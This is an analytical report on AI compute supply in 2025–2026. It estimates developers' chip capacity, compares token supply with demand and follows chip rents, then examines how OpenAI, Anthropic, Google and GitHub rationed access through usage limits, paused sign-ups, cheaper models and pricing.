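A gigawatt can power very different amounts of computing, because newer chips do more per watt. Including its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but performs 2.5 times as many operations. If OpenAI had used all of its 1.9 gigawatts for H100s, it could have run 1.3 million of them. The same power could have run GB200s equivalent to 2.3 million H100s.

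OpenAI has not published its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which leaves time for installation. The central estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The range accounts for rounding in OpenAI's figures and for uncertainty about the delay and the extra equipment. It also includes a 10 percent chance that the 1.9 gigawatts cover cooling and other building loads, in which case the total would be little more than a million.

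Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its cloud bill and the price of renting chips, and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 384,000 H100-equivalents estimated from power and 506,000 from spending. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power estimates and 3.2-fold by the spending estimates, so its growth that year is less certain than its level at the end of the year.

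### Why two watts per user is not a constant

Research and development used about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 and a larger share in 2024, so much of this power did not serve users. Assuming the 2024 share was two-thirds, the power available to serve each user nearly doubled, from about 0.6 watts in 2024 to 1.1 watts in 2025, while total power per user barely changed.

The serving half also covers business customers, who are not in the count of weekly users. But the total probably excludes the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including those machines could raise the total by up to a quarter.

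Each watt also delivered more computing in 2025. The last column of the table shows that computing power per user rose by more than half that year, and the software efficiency gains described earlier add to that increase.

Most importantly, the figures record the capacity OpenAI obtained. If it could have used three gigawatts at the end of 2025 but found only 1.9, the table would be the same. Capacity that grows in step with users may simply reflect how fast investors supplied money and cloud companies built data centres.

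The ratio of two watts per weekly user probably no longer holds. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be four to five watts each, more than double the ratio.

### The leading developers' share

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
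|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimates for the other developers rest on weaker evidence than OpenAI's. Google owned chips worth about five million H100s, but Epoch AI has to guess how many were running and what share went to its AI division, DeepMind, rather than to cloud customers or advertising. It puts that share between 32 and 67 percent. The figure for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, a late burst of growth or an error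 in the memo could explain the difference.

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were probably running, according to Epoch AI. The central estimates for five larger developers add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the running total. OpenAI alone had 10 to 15 percent. The capacity outside these five served smaller developers, freely downloadable models, image generators, scientific work and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

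A shortage at OpenAI or Anthropic therefore doesn't mean the world has no more chips. These two companies can outbid other users, and for a few years their capacity can grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI gives an example in which they start with 20 percent of world capacity and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their capacity could grow only as fast as the world total. A forecast that caps the growth of consumer AI at the growth of world chip supply would apply that limit several years too early.

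### Supply and demand in tokens

Epoch AI has also compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people want. It estimates that 3.4 million Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 percent of world computing power at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for requests with 25,000 tokens of input, and 500 million for the longest requests. It expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year if the model and request length stay the same.

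Nobody measures demand directly, so Epoch AI uses proxies. The first is Google's statement that it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products. The second is an estimate of 5 billion a second for all providers, from the technology newsletter Exponential View. Both totals have been growing about tenfold a year. If demand really grows tenfold and supply 3.4-fold, any spare capacity will soon run out:

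years until shortage = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(demand growth ÷ supply growth)

If capacity were four times demand and demand grew tenfold a year, the shortage would arrive in 1.3 years. If demand grew fivefold a year, it would take 3.6 years. The 1.3-year estimate depends on whether the tenfold figure measures growth in demand.

Google's total almost certainly counts input as well as output, and input can grow without anyone using AI more. Suppose a product handles a million requests, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. If the number of requests doubles and Google starts attaching documents that raise the input to 8,000 tokens per request, the token total grows nearly 14-fold, while the number of answers only doubles.

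The total also includes AI Overviews, which most readers never requested. Generating them still uses computing capacity, but they are weak evidence of demand because Google decides how many searches get one. When chips are scarce, Google can show fewer of them or use a smaller model. Once nearly every search has a summary, extending them to more searches can add little to the total.

Google accounts for about a quarter of Exponential View's total, so the total is not independent evidence. Epoch AI compares the total of 5 billion tokens directly with the capacity for output tokens and finds enough capacity for short and medium requests. If the total mixes input and output tokens, as Google's probably does, this comparison greatly overstates demand. Counting only output, demand would be about 560 million tokens a second for short requests and 40 million for the longest. The chips could then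 produce 36 times the demand for short requests and 13 times the demand for the longest.

That much spare capacity is hard to believe. Epoch AI's model of the same chips estimated a cost far below what OpenAI actually paid, so the model probably overstates supply by a wide margin. Developers also use about half their chips for research, and providers need spare chips for busy hours. Still, token totals alone give no sign that demand had passed supply by early 2026.

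Comparing tenfold growth with 3.4-fold growth has a more basic problem. Both totals count only tokens that providers served, so there must have been enough chips to produce them. The 3.4-fold growth in supply assumes a fixed model and request length. The remaining factor of about three must have come from more efficient or smaller models, idle capacity, or chips previously used for something else. Epoch AI acknowledges that efficiency has probably made the growth in tokens possible. The comparison may also understate demand, because neither total includes tokens that providers refused to produce.

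For its other proxy, Epoch AI tries to estimate unmet demand by supposing that software engineers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at the biggest technology companies. Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens a day each. Some engineers at Apple may spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. In a 2025 survey, 47 percent of developers used AI daily. If that share of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers used AI at Meta's and Apple's rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the chips could supply with the longest inputs.

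But $300 a day is a limit on spending, and few engineers are likely to have reached it every day. If 14 million engineers spent that much on 250 working days, the bill would be about $1 trillion a year, roughly as much as the industry's investment in chips and data centres in 2026. Most employers could not pay that. The lower figure, based on what Meta's staff used, is a better guide to demand at current prices, and the chips could meet it even with the longest inputs.

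Evidence from a single provider also points to fast growth. The number of tokens passing through OpenAI's interface for developers rose from 6 billion a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion at the end of March 2026, a rate of six- to ninefold a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. This traffic comes from software developers and businesses, though, so it is a poor measure of how much people use ChatGPT on personal accounts. For them, the best figure is still the 5.8-fold growth in messages in the year to June 2025.

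Together, the proxies make it likely that agent use grew faster than the stock of chips in early 2026. They do not show how large the shortfall was, or whether ordinary chat alone would have caused one.

### Planning for growth

When demand jumps, supply takes a long time to catch up. Plants that make chips, and the fast memory those chips need, take years to build. A data centre then needs a site, a building and a grid connection. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, told the Wall Street Journal in spring 2026 that buyers had already taken all the power available through the end of the year. Installing the hardware takes less time. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to get delivered hardware running in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year.

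Developers therefore have to order capacity long before they know how many people will want it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that the company planned for tenfold growth and saw about eightyfold. Epoch AI gets the same number from Anthropic's revenue, which went from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Treated as a tripling and repeated for four quarters, this gives 3⁴ = 81. (The unrounded figures give 123, so the number is very sensitive to rounding.)

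The eightyfold figure is three months of growth expressed as a yearly rate, and the actual planning error was much smaller. At a steady tenfold yearly pace, Anthropic's annualized revenue would have reached about $16 billion by the end of March. It reached $30 billion, nearly twice as much. The tenfold plan was already ambitious, since it meant repeating the growth of 2025, which Epoch AI calls the fastest ever for a company of that size. Even a company that plans for very fast growth can be wrong by a factor of two within a quarter and be unable to get the missing chips from its normal suppliers. Anthropic rented an entire data centre, with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI.

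Ordering twice as much to be safe could have been worse. Suppose a company with revenue of $9 billion expects tenfold growth and commits 60 percent of that expected revenue, or $54 billion, to computing. If revenue grows only fivefold, to $45 billion, the company can't pay for its chips even if it spends nothing else. If demand grows twentyfold, the company has to turn away about half of it, which is painful but won't bankrupt it. This gives a careful company a reason to order too little.

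Data centre owners face a similar choice between high rents for a few months and a thin but fairly safe margin for years. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build and can earn $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared that revenue figure with builders' disclosures and found that it matches what customers pay on contracts of three to six months. Five-year contracts bring in only $9.7 to $18.7 billion per gigawatt each year, while the construction cost alone, spread over five years, is around $10 billion a year. The size of the discount on five-year contracts suggests that owners did not expect the high rents to last.

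### What chip rents show

Chip rental prices are a useful check on this evidence because they rise when buyers compete for too few chips, regardless of user counts. In early 2026, the price of an hour on a Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, according to an index by the price-data company Ornn, reported by The Decoder. CoreWeave had already raised its prices by more than 20 percent in late 2025 and begun requiring three-year contracts from smaller customers. Bank of America analysts expected demand to exceed supply until at least 2029.

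GPU rents rose until the autumn and then fell. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reports the figures below from Ornn's index of actual transactions. The peaks are calculated from the reported percentage falls.

| Chip | Peak rent per hour | Rent on 23 November 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | about $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |
| B200 | about $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | 8.8% |
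| H200 | about $7.77 (11 November) | $6.53 | 16% |

SpaceX, which now rents out AI chips on a large scale, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to SemiAnalysis. The new price matches what Anthropic and Google pay for large quantities. Small customers had been paying extra to get any chips at all, and that premium has largely gone.

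Other reports from the same weeks are consistent with this. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who suspect that some AI start-ups committed to more capacity than they could use. Elon Musk disputes that SpaceX's prices are falling overall. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports him as saying that groups of up to about 5,000 chips have become cheaper while some larger, tightly connected clusters have become more expensive. Musk has an obvious interest in high rents, but his claim is plausible because training a large model takes thousands of closely linked chips, which scattered spare servers can't replace.

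The recent fall is also small compared with the rise before it. If the Blackwell chip in Ornn's spring figure was a B200, its rental price on 23 November was still more than twice the April level. Silicon Data, another data company, found a smaller increase. Its average spot price for renting a B200 was 28 percent higher in November than in May, and the price on two-year contracts was up 14 percent, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

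Such disagreements are common because the indexes cover different deals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and $3.53 in advertised prices. Comparing an advertised price from one month with a transaction price from the next would show a fall of more than a fifth even if neither price had changed. Spot prices also swing more than the market as a whole. Developers such as OpenAI get most of their chips on long contracts, so a modest change in their needs can have a large effect on the price of the few chips left over.

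Chip rents can also fall for reasons other than people using AI less. SpaceX plans to install large numbers of Nvidia's next generation of chips in 2027, so it has a reason to rent out its current ones quickly at a lower price. The H200, from an older generation, would lose value even in a growing market.

By late 2026 the shortage had eased for small buyers and older chips but, judging by rents, the market was still much tighter than in the spring. Anthropic's plans are the biggest unknown. It will not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, according to SemiAnalysis, and SpaceX is already offering them for about $5 an hour from early 2027. An Anthropic executive has told analysts that the wider agreement with SpaceX will not run past the middle of 2027, while Musk says the company wants to rent much more, as 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) reports. Anthropic is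 due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, under a contract that can be ended with 90 days' notice after early 2027.

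## How providers rationed access

A provider with too few chips can raise its prices or limit what people can do at current prices. In spring 2026, Heim told Scientific American that AI companies preferred limits because they let everyone keep using the service. Some limits reduce the number of users a company reports, while others reduce only the computing each person uses.

### Turning people away

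In the months after its launch, ChatGPT often had more visitors than its servers could handle. At busy times the website showed a notice that it was "at capacity", and people had to come back later. Those who returned the next day still counted as weekly users, though they may have sent fewer messages, while those who gave up weren't counted at all.

Pausing sign-ups protects service for existing customers by turning new ones away. OpenAI stopped selling ChatGPT Plus subscriptions in mid-November 2023, when a surge in use after its first developer conference exceeded its capacity, and resumed about a month later. The pause limited the number of subscribers but not the number of weekly users, because people who wanted to pay could still use the free version, which ran a smaller model and needed less computing per message.

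GitHub did something similar with Copilot, its programming assistant. On 20 April 2026, it paused new sign-ups for the Student, Pro and Pro+ plans but left the free plan open. In *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* (2026), GitHub explained that long-running agents, often several at once, used far more computing than the plans were built for, and that a handful of requests could now cost more than a plan's monthly price. Sign-ups began to reopen on 17 June (*Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening*, GitHub, 2026). During those 58 days, the number of subscribers could hardly grow, whatever the demand, and it could easily fall because GitHub was offering refunds to anyone who cancelled before 20 May.

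### Capping what each person does

The simplest cap is a fixed number of messages or images, which reduces how much each person uses a service but leaves the number of users almost unchanged. After OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in late March 2025, Sam Altman wrote that heavy use was "melting" the company's chips. He announced temporary limits and said free users would soon get three images a day. A free user at that limit could make at most 21 images a week, but making one was enough to be counted as a weekly user.

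Long-running agents made message counts a poor way to limit computing, so providers began to limit the amount of work instead. *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026) describes two such limits on Claude from a subscriber's point of view. The first restricts short bursts of heavy use within a five-hour window, which opens with the user's first message. The second restricts total use over a week and resets at a fixed time every seven days. GitHub also has session and weekly limits for Copilot. It says the session limit prevents overload at busy times and the weekly limit controls the cost of agents that run for hours.

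Anthropic introduced the weekly limits on 28 August 2025. In its announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), it said it expected them to affect less than 5 percent of subscribers. One user on a $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. VentureBeat reported that under the new limits, most subscribers to the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, Anthropic's mid-sized model, and 24 to 40 hours of the larger Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so nobody could reach the Sonnet limit without running more than one session at once.

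Five-hour limits mostly change when people use a service, while weekly limits lower how much they use it overall. Both also change people's habits. Vonk, for example, saves heavy work for just after the weekly reset, when an agent has a full allowance to use. The provider's records would show a burst of activity then, even though the need for the work may have arisen days earlier.

### Giving cheaper answers

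Sending requests to a smaller model saves computing power without turning users away. ChatGPT's automatic mode does this for simple questions, and Heim mentions that Anthropic made Sonnet the default in place of a larger model. Copilot subscribers who reach their weekly limit can keep working if they let GitHub choose the model. Google restricted free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand in November 2025, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*.

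When a provider routes messages to a model that uses less computation per token, the number of users and messages stays the same. A forecaster who saw steady growth in messages might conclude that the provider had plenty of chips, when it had reduced the computation used for each message. Still, routing by itself is weak evidence of a shortage, since a provider with idle chips would also want to save money.

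A provider can also keep the same model but have it reason less before it answers. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming agent, from high to medium. Users could change the setting back, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that most kept the new default even after the company added notices and an effort selector. A default can therefore save nearly as much computing as a compulsory limit. Lower effort reduces the number of tokens per request, which outsiders rarely see, but doesn't change the number of requests unless people have to ask again because the first answer was worse.

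### Delaying and closing products

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video app. The Decoder reported that the app and website would go offline on 26 April and the developer version in September. A spokesperson told Engadget that the decision came "as we focus and compute demand grows" (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026).

Sora also had other problems. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that its downloads had fallen 45 percent by January. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (2026) adds that it used a great deal of computing without earning enough to justify it, and that industry sources thought it had fallen behind its competitors. Sevilla and colleagues roughly estimate that running Sora in late 2025 cost $250 million, which would be about a tenth of what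 OpenAI spent on serving users in an average quarter of that year. By March, closing the app probably saved less than that, because fewer people were using it. The chip shortage probably gave OpenAI more reason to close Sora, but a popular or profitable app would have been more likely to survive the shortage.

When a provider closes a product, its users disappear from the usage figures, which makes it look as if people had lost interest. The figures also exclude products that never launch. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was shelving projects because it lacked the computing power for them, according to The Decoder. Delays can have other causes. In April 2026, when Anthropic was short of chips, it gave its Mythos model only to selected large firms, but it attributed the restriction to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws.

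### Anthropic's spring of 2026

Anthropic had the most visible shortage of any large provider. The Decoder reports that its developer interface was available 98.95 percent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, which means it was down for almost 23 hours. Established cloud companies usually maintain 99.99 percent, or about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but switched to OpenAI because of the outages.

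Over ten weeks, Anthropic made a series of changes that affected how far a subscription would go:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort in Claude Code falls from high to medium |
| 13 March | Five-hour limits double outside weekday peak hours |
| 26 March | Five-hour limits start to run down faster during weekday peak hours |
| 26 March | A software update makes Claude Code repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning |
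| 28 March | The doubling outside peak hours ends |
| 7 April | Default reasoning effort returns to high |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the fault from 26 March |
| 23 April | Anthropic resets all subscribers' limits |
| 6 May | Claude Code's five-hour limits double and its peak-hour reduction ends |
| 13 May | Claude Code's weekly limits rise by 50 percent |

Anthropic first tried to shift use away from busy hours with its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026), which doubled the five-hour usage limits except on weekdays from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time (afternoon in Europe). Two weeks later, the company tightened the limits during those hours for both free users and subscribers. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, attributed the change to "growing demand" in a post on X, quoted in TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026).

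Weekly limits stayed the same, so the new rule mainly affected when people could work. Peak hours made up 30 of the week's 168 hours, and Shihipar advised people with heavy background jobs to run them at other times. Moving a job from the morning to the night relieves a shortage at the busiest hours even if total token use stays the same. Shihipar expected about 7 percent of users to reach limits they would not have reached before. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan were the most affected, while about 2 percent of those on the $200 plan were expected to reach the new limits, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

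Some subscribers soon complained of using up a five-hour limit in 20 minutes. The peak-hour rule was one possible cause, but the faulty update came out on the same day. The update was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later step. The text then no longer matched the stored context, so the chips had to process it again. Anthropic believes this caused the reports of limits draining too quickly, and the extra processing must have added some load at a time when chips were scarce.

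The promotion then ended on 28 March, halving the allowance outside peak hours. A subscriber who worked only in the evenings could have lost half of each five-hour allowance that weekend without being affected by the new rule or the fault. Complaints from late March are therefore poor evidence of how much the peak-hour limits restricted people.

Anthropic also looked for ways to admit fewer heavy users. It stopped outside tools such as the agent OpenClaw from using flat-rate subscriptions. In April it showed some visitors a price list in which the Pro plan no longer included Claude Code. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, the company's head of growth called this a test on about 2 percent of new sign-ups.

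On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it was renting the xAI data centre, which by then belonged to SpaceX. In the same announcement, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for paying users and removed the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max subscribers. These changes let people work when they wanted but did not raise the weekly limits. A week later, a temporary offer raised Claude Code's weekly limits by half (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026).

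Anthropic attributed the higher limits to the new capacity and its other recent deals. But the limits took effect on the day of the announcement, while the SpaceX chips were due to become available over the following month. The company must have already had spare capacity or been willing to run its existing chips harder for a few weeks because it knew more were coming.

Anthropic extended the temporary increase in weekly limits several times. On 18 August it said it hoped to make the increase permanent but capacity might be tight in the coming weeks. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reports that the permanent increase, from 14 September, was 25 percent. If Anthropic measured this from the standard limit, subscribers' weekly limits ended up a sixth lower than during the temporary increase.

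### Limits in late 2026

| Service | Without a subscription | With a subscription |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unlimited text chat | Weekly limits on agent work, plus five-hour limits on the Plus plan |
| Gemini | Only Flash-Lite, the smallest model | Larger models on dearer plans, with limits based on computing used |
| Claude | Five-hour limits | Weekly limits, plus five-hour limits for all but verified Ultra subscribers |

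Ordinary chat has become nearly unlimited on ChatGPT. By August 2026, free users could send as many text messages as they liked, according to Bonifacic's *ChatGPT* (2026). Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* reports that OpenAI has promised to keep subscribers' conversations with its fast Instant model unlimited.

The tighter limits apply to agents and larger models. OpenAI dropped the five-hour limits on ChatGPT Work and Codex after releasing GPT-5.6, but brought them back for Plus subscribers on 25 August. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs both products, said the limits help OpenAI manage its computing and stop newer users from spending a whole week's allowance by accident (Gangwar, 2026, *Bad news*). In November, OpenAI began a test that gives a few Pro subscribers a single allowance for ordinary chat and agent work. It plans to extend this to Plus and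 Business plans in December, and expects only a small number of heavy users to reach their limits sooner.

Google has moved towards counting the computing used by each request against an allowance. It made this change in the Gemini app in May and planned to do the same in Gemini Notebook, its research tool, from September (Li, 2026, *Gemini Notebook switching to compute-based usage limits, like Gemini app*). Since 9 October, people without a subscription have had access only to the Flash-Lite model (Google, *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*). The cheapest plan, AI Plus, adds the mid-sized Flash model but not Pro, while subscribers to the two more expensive plans keep their existing access (Mehta, 2026, *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*).

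Anthropic no longer applies Claude's five-hour limits to verified subscribers on the $200 plan, now called Ultra. Some newer accounts keep the limit until Anthropic has verified them, which the company says is meant to combat fraud and abuse (EconoTimes, *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*, 2026).

Google's recent cut to usage limits appears to be larger than OpenAI's, although both changes were reported in the past two weeks with a figure of 40 percent. OpenAI found that it had been deducting too little from subscribers' allowances since the launch of GPT-6.2. After the correction, people could reach their limits up to 40 percent faster, according to *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026). This means they can do as little as 71 percent (1/1.4) of the work they could before, a cut of up to 29 percent. *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage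 limits* (McNeal, 2026) describes reports from subscribers to Google's most expensive plan that their allowance fell by 40 percent on 1 December. The plan's five-hour limit now only spreads the load on Google's machines and no longer stops people from working.

### Why a provider sets a limit

Scarce chips are only one reason to limit use. A provider may also want to protect its profit margin or stop people from reselling access. Some apparent limits are software faults. Companies often give several reasons at once. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits in 2025, it mentioned strain on its systems, the cost of serving extreme users, account sharing and resale.

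The timing of a limit helps distinguish these explanations. An agent that runs for ten hours costs about as much in electricity and chip rental at night as it does in the morning, so a company worried only about its margin would limit total use. A company short of chips gains most by limiting use during the busiest hours. Anthropic's peak-hour rule therefore points to a chip shortage. The reported change to Google's five-hour limit also suggests concern about busy periods, though Google may just want to use its machines more evenly.

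Subscribers who reached Claude's weekly limit in 2025 could buy more use at the rates Anthropic charges developers, so the company must have had some capacity left. The weekly limit therefore worked largely as a cap on how much use a flat fee would cover. It could still ease a shortage, because many people stop when they have to pay for each request.

Measures against abuse tend to apply to particular kinds of account. On 10 April 2026, GitHub stopped offering free trials of Copilot Pro because people were abusing them, but kept selling the plan (GitHub, 2026). A shortage of computing alone would not easily explain this, since new paying customers could use just as much as trial users. GitHub did have a shortage as well, however. On the same day, according to The Decoder, it announced tighter limits for subscribers because of rapid growth and heavy use, and ten days later it paused paid sign-ups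 too.

The lower reasoning effort in Claude Code is the hardest case to judge. Alderson, a technology blogger, saw it as one of several steps by which Anthropic made its products worse to free up chips. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, noted that weaker settings conveniently reduced the load. Anthropic says it wanted to shorten long waits, during which the program could seem frozen, and that it never deliberately degrades its models. The timing partly supports Anthropic's account. It restored the higher setting on 7 April, when the peak-hour limits were still in force and the SpaceX deal was a month away, which would have been an odd time to do so if saving chips had been the main purpose. But users were complaining loudly, and Anthropic may have decided that keeping them mattered more than saving chips.

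Usage limits that rise when new chips arrive are the best public evidence of scarcity, and May 2026 is the clearest example. But providers sometimes raise limits for other reasons. In October, OpenAI reversed a planned cut for its $200 plan after subscribers objected, and doubled the limits on its Pro plans. It may have already had the capacity or taken it from other uses. To treat a higher limit as evidence of scarcity, an outsider would need to know whether new chips came into service at about the same time.

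The two explanations for OpenAI closing Sora, scarce chips and low earnings, also partly overlap. A chip that is making a video for a free user can't write code for a paying customer at the same time, so in a shortage the cost of the video includes the revenue the chip could have earned from coding. Scarcity therefore raised the return that Sora had to earn.

### Observed use in a shortage

Latent demand is the use there would be at current prices if no limits, queues or outages held it back. A provider can record only the use it serves:

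observed use = the smaller of latent demand and capacity

Ticket sales for a sold-out concert have the same problem, because they show how many seats the hall has but not how many people wanted to come. Statisticians call such data censored. In the following invented example, latent demand grows by exactly 50 percent every quarter:

| Quarter | Latent demand | Capacity | Observed use | Growth in observed use |
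|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 80 | – |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 110 | 38% |
| 3 | 180 | 130 | 130 | 18% |
| 4 | 270 | 300 | 270 | 108% |

At the end of the third quarter, 28 percent of demand is going unserved, so growth seems to be slowing. A forecaster might think that the market is close to saturation and underestimate future demand. Then new chips arrive and use more than doubles. If the forecaster now extends that rate, the forecast for the fifth quarter will be about 560, when demand will be only 405.

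The rule has to be applied hour by hour. Suppose a provider can serve 100 units an hour, and people want 150 in a busy hour and 40 in a quiet one. Average demand is 95, below capacity, but the provider serves only 140 of the 190 units people want. It misses more than a quarter of demand even though 30 percent of its capacity goes unused, so a provider can have idle chips at night and still have a real shortage. If peak-hour limits persuade people to move 30 units of work to the quiet hour, the same chips can serve 170 units.

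Limits on each user hide demand in a different way. Suppose a service has 100 subscribers, of whom 95 want 10 units of work a week and five want 400, for a total of 2,950 units. A cap of 100 units per person affects only the five heavy users and leaves the number of weekly users at 100, but it reduces observed use to 1,450 units, less than half of what subscribers want. A provider can truthfully say that a limit affects 5 percent of its subscribers while holding back most of the demand for computing.

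Latent demand includes use that wouldn't bring in enough revenue to cover the cost of the chips it needs. On a flat subscription, an extra hour of agent work costs the user nothing, so some people will run agents for results they hardly value. Removing every limit would increase that use as well as more valuable use. Counting refused requests doesn't measure latent demand accurately either, because people who get an error message often try again.

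Nobody outside the companies can observe latent demand directly, but several signs suggest that a shortage is holding it back:

- Paying customers can't sign up, as with ChatGPT Plus in 2023 and Copilot in 2026.
- Outages and slow replies become common, especially at busy times. Alderson found that Alibaba's cloud service was producing a median of only 6 tokens a second from its leading model in early 2026.
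- The provider offers extra use at quiet times or tightens limits at busy ones.
- It withdraws features that people still want. During its shortage, Anthropic temporarily removed some older models from Claude Code and turned off suggested prompts, according to Alderson.
- Use jumps soon after new capacity arrives, without a new product or a lower price to explain it.
- Chip rents rise, as they did in early 2026.

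Each sign can have causes other than a shortage. For example, a faulty update can cause an outage even when a data centre has plenty of idle chips. Several signs at once are much harder to explain without a shortage, and Anthropic showed most of these signs in spring 2026.

In late 2026, the signs of rationing are weaker for ordinary chat. ChatGPT offers unlimited text messages, so a chip shortage is probably not reducing its weekly users by much. Token totals are a less reliable measure of demand than user counts, because the remaining limits apply mostly to agents and large models, which use the most tokens per person.

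## How scarcity shaped prices

An AI provider's costs rise with use, unlike those of ordinary software, so a provider that charges a flat monthly fee earns the most from the subscribers who use it least. Heim told Scientific American that people on a $20 plan often use more computing than $20 can buy.

### A $20 plan with three kinds of user

The following numbers are invented, and describe one month on a $20 plan with 100 subscribers:

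| Subscribers | Computing cost each | Total cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 light users | $3 | $240 | $1,360 profit |
| 17 medium users | $15 | $255 | $85 profit |
| 3 heavy users | $200 | $600 | $540 loss |
| All 100 | $10.95 on average | $1,095 | $905 profit |

The average subscriber brings in about $9 of profit, but each heavy user loses the company $180. The plan works as long as heavy users are rare, but advertising it as unlimited attracts more of them. The offer is a bargain for someone who wants $200 worth of computing and makes no difference to someone who wants $3 worth. If five more heavy users replaced five light ones, costs would rise to $2,080 and the plan would lose $80.

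Raising the fee could increase the loss. If the company charges $25 and 25 light users leave, revenue falls to $1,875 but costs fall only to $2,005, so the loss grows to $130. Economists call this adverse selection, and health insurers face it when healthy people drop their cover. The company does better if it caps usage on the $20 plan and sells the eight heavy users a separate $200 plan. The heavy users then pay their own costs, and the other 92 subscribers bring in $1,360 of profit.

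VentureBeat's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Pro $100 tier with 5x usage limits for Codex* mentions that some people compared Claude's subscriptions to an all-you-can-eat buffet, since power users and outside agents could use tokens worth more than the subscription price. In April 2026, Anthropic excluded outside agents from its flat-rate plans but let subscribers keep using them for a separate charge.

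### Plans and prices since 2023

ChatGPT's first paid plan mainly sold access when demand was high. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) offered access at peak times, faster replies and early use of new features for $20 a month, and said subscriptions would help pay for free access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT pay subscription for $20 a month* adds that the site was often overloaded and that OpenAI was looking for ways to cover its high running costs. Guaranteed access at peak times would have been worth little if OpenAI had had plenty of chips.

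The $200 Pro plan, ten times the price of Plus, followed in December 2024. It included unlimited use of o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model, and a mode in which o1 used more computing for its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* justifies the plan on the grounds that such capabilities need much more computing. A month later, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was losing money on Pro because people used it much more than expected.

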